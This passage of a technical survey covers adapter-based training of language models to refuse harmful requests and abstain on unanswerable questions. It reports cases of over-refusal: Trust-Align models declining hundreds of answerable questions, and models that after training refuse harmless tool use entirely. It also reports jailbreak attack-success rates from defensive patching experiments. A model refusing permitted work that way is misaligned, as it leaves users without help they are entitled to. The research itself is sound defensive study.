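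A model can also lose relevant text while it is working. To save memory, some software discards part of what the model has stored about a long document, which may include the passage with the answer. *Compression-Aware Abstention* (2026) describes a rank-16 adapter that teaches Qwen2.5-7B to decline in such cases. On a test of finding facts hidden in long texts, the adapter lowered the rate of made-up answers by 36 to 43 percentage points, even in texts four times as long as any in training. But its reliability varied with how much was discarded. In the longest texts, it declined between 0% and 76% of the questions it should have, depending on the setting.

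Training on near-matches may help here, as it does with harmful requests. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) describes training a rank-16 adapter for Qwen2.5-3B on questions that need several facts. The training compares the model's tendency to answer with its tendency to abstain as the evidence grows, so that it learns to abstain until it has enough. Two neighbouring examples may differ by a single fact, just as a forbidden request and its permitted counterpart differ only in purpose.

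Models trained to abstain often abstain too much. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests two Trust-Align models on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. The 3-billion-parameter model declined 395 answerable questions, 43% of which it had answered correctly before being trained to abstain. The 7-billion-parameter model declined 401, of which it had previously answered 52% correctly. Part of this is due to a difference in policy, since Trust-Align models learn to answer only from the retrieved documents, while the benchmark also accepts answers from memory.

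A model can also learn to say what information is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for answering correctly, abstaining when information is missing, and identifying what is missing. On *DeclineCraft*, it correctly declined 87.7% of unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of answerable ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly declined the same share of unanswerable questions and attempted 78.7% of answerable ones. Neither these results nor the Trust-Align results are known to involve adapters.

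Direct comparisons of LoRA and full finetuning are scarce here too. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024), an earlier paper on teaching models to say "I don't know", used rank-64 adapters for multiple-choice questions and full finetuning for open-ended ones, so differences between the two sets of results could come from the training method or the question type.

A developer who wants a model to both refuse unsafe requests and say "I don't know" may have to choose which to teach first. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on both in sequence. Teaching safety refusals first substantially reduced general ability and correct answers, while teaching "I don't know" first preserved them.

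Refusing harmful requests and refusing unanswerable questions are closely related inside these models. Son and colleagues wrote 213 groups of four matched prompts, each with a harmful request, an unanswerable question, and an answerable version of each. The activation directions for the two refusals had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. A classifier trained to separate harmful requests from their permitted versions also separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on the unanswerable and answerable questions separated harmful requests from permitted ones with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Training for one kind of refusal could easily affect the other, so developers should test both after changing either.

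### Changing the policy without retraining

A company with two or three products can train an adapter for each policy and switch between them. This becomes impractical if customers choose their own combinations of rules, since eight optional rules allow 2⁸ = 256 policies.

An early answer was to make the refusal rate adjustable. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained Llama 3 8B to begin each response with a special token that marks it as either a refusal or an answer. The model learns to write the matching kind of response after each marker. When the model is in use, the developer reads the probability of the refusal marker and applies a threshold T:

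refuse if p(refusal marker | request) > T

If the probability is 0.3, the model refuses at T = 0.2 and answers at T = 0.5. The developer can change T at any time, or try many values on a test set and pick one that keeps mistaken refusals below a limit.

The training data had about 10,000 refusals, ordinary conversations and, in some runs, about 1,000 borderline permitted requests. With the borderline requests included, adjusting the threshold gave a better trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals than training without markers. But if the model gives a permitted request a higher refusal probability than a forbidden one, no threshold will get both right.

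Jain and colleagues also tried a separate marker for each of five reasons to refuse, such as safety or missing information. Suppressing one marker generally reduced refusals of that kind, with little effect on most of the others. However, the model kept refusing requests that treat it as a person even when that marker was suppressed, partly because those requests overlap with other categories. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes later work that trained with category markers and found separate activation directions for the categories, which gave another way to control refusals by category.

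The method should work with adapters, but a new token has no learned meaning, and LoRA normally leaves the model's token representations frozen. The developer would therefore have to train the new tokens' representations as well, or use existing words as markers.

*Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) generates a new adapter for each set of rules. Each rule covers one subject, such as privacy, violence or misinformation. A frozen model turns the text of each rule into a list of numbers. A small trainable network combines the lists for the rules that are switched on, and a second network turns the result into the matrices A and B of a rank-32 adapter. The adapter applies to the attention and MLP matrices, with the same weights in every layer.

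To train the generator, Pathmanathan and Huang had the target model answer each harmful request four times: with all the rules in its prompt, with all but the relevant one, with only the relevant one, and with none. They then trained the generator to produce adapters that lead the model to give the matching response without any rules in its prompt. They followed this with DPO, using pairs that favour the response matching the current set of rules.

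They used two R1-Distill Qwen models. The table gives the share of safe responses with every rule switched on, and the average number of tokens per request for the larger model.

| Method | 1.5B: safe | 7B: safe | 7B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.8% | 80.0% | not reported |
| Rules in the prompt | 87.5% | 93.6% | 2,082 |
| Separate model finetuned for these rules | 84.5% | 97.0% | 633 |
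| Generated adapter | 90.1% | 97.6% | 577 |

The generated adapter was about as safe as the separately finetuned 7B model and needed about a quarter as many tokens as putting the rules in the prompt. Switching rules off was less precise. With the misinformation and privacy rules off, the number of responses in which the 7B model's reasoning mentioned misinformation policy fell from 266 to 61, and the number mentioning privacy policy fell from 172 to 81. Mentions of the sexual-content policy hardly changed (from 97 to 100). But with the privacy and sexual-content rules off, mentions of misinformation policy rose from 266 to 359.

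Switching off a rule also does not guarantee that the model will answer. For violence and some other subjects, responses stayed safe without the rule because the original model already tended to refuse. A publisher that wants help with violent fiction might still get refusals.

With eight rules, the training procedure covers at most 18 of the 256 combinations, so the generator's ability to handle pairs of switched-off rules it had not trained on is encouraging. But Pathmanathan and Huang tested only new combinations of familiar rules. Given a new rule, such as the civics tutor's ban on manipulating voters, the generator might produce an adapter that does little or one that refuses all political requests. Their main results also include safety and token counts but no scores for over-refusal or reasoning, although they state in the abstract that task performance does not suffer.

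### Adding refusals in stages

Developers usually learn about jailbreaks a few at a time. Mou and colleagues simulated this by dividing the 15 kinds of jailbreak in their training data into three groups and adding one group per round. They compared LoRA with SFT against full finetuning with DPO, using only harmful requests for both.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak attacks | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 |
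|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.05% | 7.65 | 70.43% | 71.2% |
| LoRA, round 1 | 32.55% | 7.90 | 70.18% | 71.2% |
| LoRA, round 2 | 21.70% | 7.65 | 70.00% | 70.4% |
| LoRA, round 3 | 14.55% | 7.63 | 69.83% | 70.2% |
| Full finetuning, round 3 | 21.35% | 7.85 | 69.75% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.30% | 7.43 | 54.48% | 45.8% |
| LoRA, round 1 | 10.80% | 7.39 | 54.06% | 45.8% |
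| LoRA, round 2 | 5.75% | 7.22 | 53.54% | 46.4% |
| LoRA, round 3 | 1.50% | 7.16 | 53.70% | 45.8% |
| Full finetuning, round 3 | 8.65% | 7.28 | 44.65% | 47.6% |

Each LoRA round made both models safer, and neither lost more than about a point on MMLU or MATH-500. Llama's conversation score fell slightly in every round, by 0.27 points in total, which could become a problem if it continued over many updates.

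The comparison with full finetuning is weak evidence about LoRA itself, because the loss also changed, and SFT had taught stronger refusal than DPO in the earlier experiments. Full finetuning with SFT was not tested, and it might have been even safer and lost more capability. Llama's low MMLU score after full finetuning is probably due to another formatting problem or over-refusal, since its mathematics score rose.

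Training in stages worked less well than training on everything together. After three rounds, WildJailbreak attack success was 14.55% on Qwen and 1.50% on Llama, compared with 7.80% and 0.45% after the single LoRA run on all 15 kinds of jailbreak. MMLU and MATH-500 scores fell by about the same amount either way. A developer who still has the old data could therefore retrain one adapter on all the data after each round. This would also keep the rank of the update fixed, whereas merging a new rank-8 adapter in each of three rounds can produce a combined update of rank 24.

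Mou and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks were fixed in advance. Real attackers can study the patched model and look for requests that still work, so a third round might face attacks designed to get past the second. The experiment shows that an adapter can learn to refuse known attacks over successive rounds, but not that it can keep up with attackers who adapt to it. The experiment also didn't measure over-refusal, which might increase as each round adds more refusals to the training data and no permitted requests.

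Later finetuning can weaken learned refusals even when the new data is harmless. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* reports that full finetuning weakened them more than LoRA did.

### Does refusing in chat carry over to using tools?

An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example to open web pages, send messages or make payments. A written refusal is little use if the agent has already carried out the harmful request. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested whether training a model to refuse in chat also stops it from using a tool for such a request.

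Seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters were given a tool that fetches a web page. Each of 296 harmful requests included the address of a relevant page and was paired with a harmless request to summarize the same page. When the models called the tool for a harmful request before any training, they also wrote a refusal in the same turn 33.6% of the time.

Nawal and colleagues then trained a rank-16 QLoRA adapter for each model on 80 harmful requests with short refusals and 80 harmless requests with answers from GPT-4o. The adapters covered all attention and MLP matrices and trained for three epochs, or about 60 steps. None of the examples involved tools. The table shows how often each model called the tool before and after training.

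| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% → 50.7% | 100% → 99.0% |
| Hermes-3 8B | 84.5% → 29.7% | 99.7% → 94.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 89.9% → 28.4% | 100% → 95.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% → 28.0% | 100% → 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% → 99.0% | 99.3% → 100% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% → 0% | 95.3% → 0% |

Refusal partly carried over in the first three models. They made far fewer harmful calls and still used the tool for nearly all harmless requests, but they fetched the page for 28% to 51% of harmful requests. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmful calls, but it refused to use the tool for about a fifth of the harmless requests.

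The other three runs failed. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool, perhaps because every training example, harmful or harmless, had a plain-text reply. Qwen produced repeated fragments of tool calls, so its 99% reflects broken output more than compliance. Nawal and colleagues used the same training recipe and random seed for all seven models, and other settings might have prevented some of these failures.

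Fewer tool calls do not necessarily mean less harm. Before training, Mistral-7B rarely called the tool for harmful requests, but it gave harmful answers from memory to 59.5% of them. The results after training cover only the calls, not the answers. Fetching a page is also a mild action, and a content moderator might legitimately want to do it even when the page is harmful. Results could differ for tools that send messages or money.

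Warnings reduced harmful calls less than the successful adapters did. A safety warning in the system prompt, combined with a tool description that discouraged unsafe use, lowered harmful calls by an average of 14 points across six models. The adapters lowered them by 20 to 62 points in the three models where training worked best.

The next step is to add tool decisions to the training set. If the civics tutor could send text messages, its examples should include a request to frighten voters, which it declines without sending anything, and a request to send voters polling times, which it carries out with the tool. Nawal and colleagues propose comparing this training with training on chat refusals alone, using the same amount of data.
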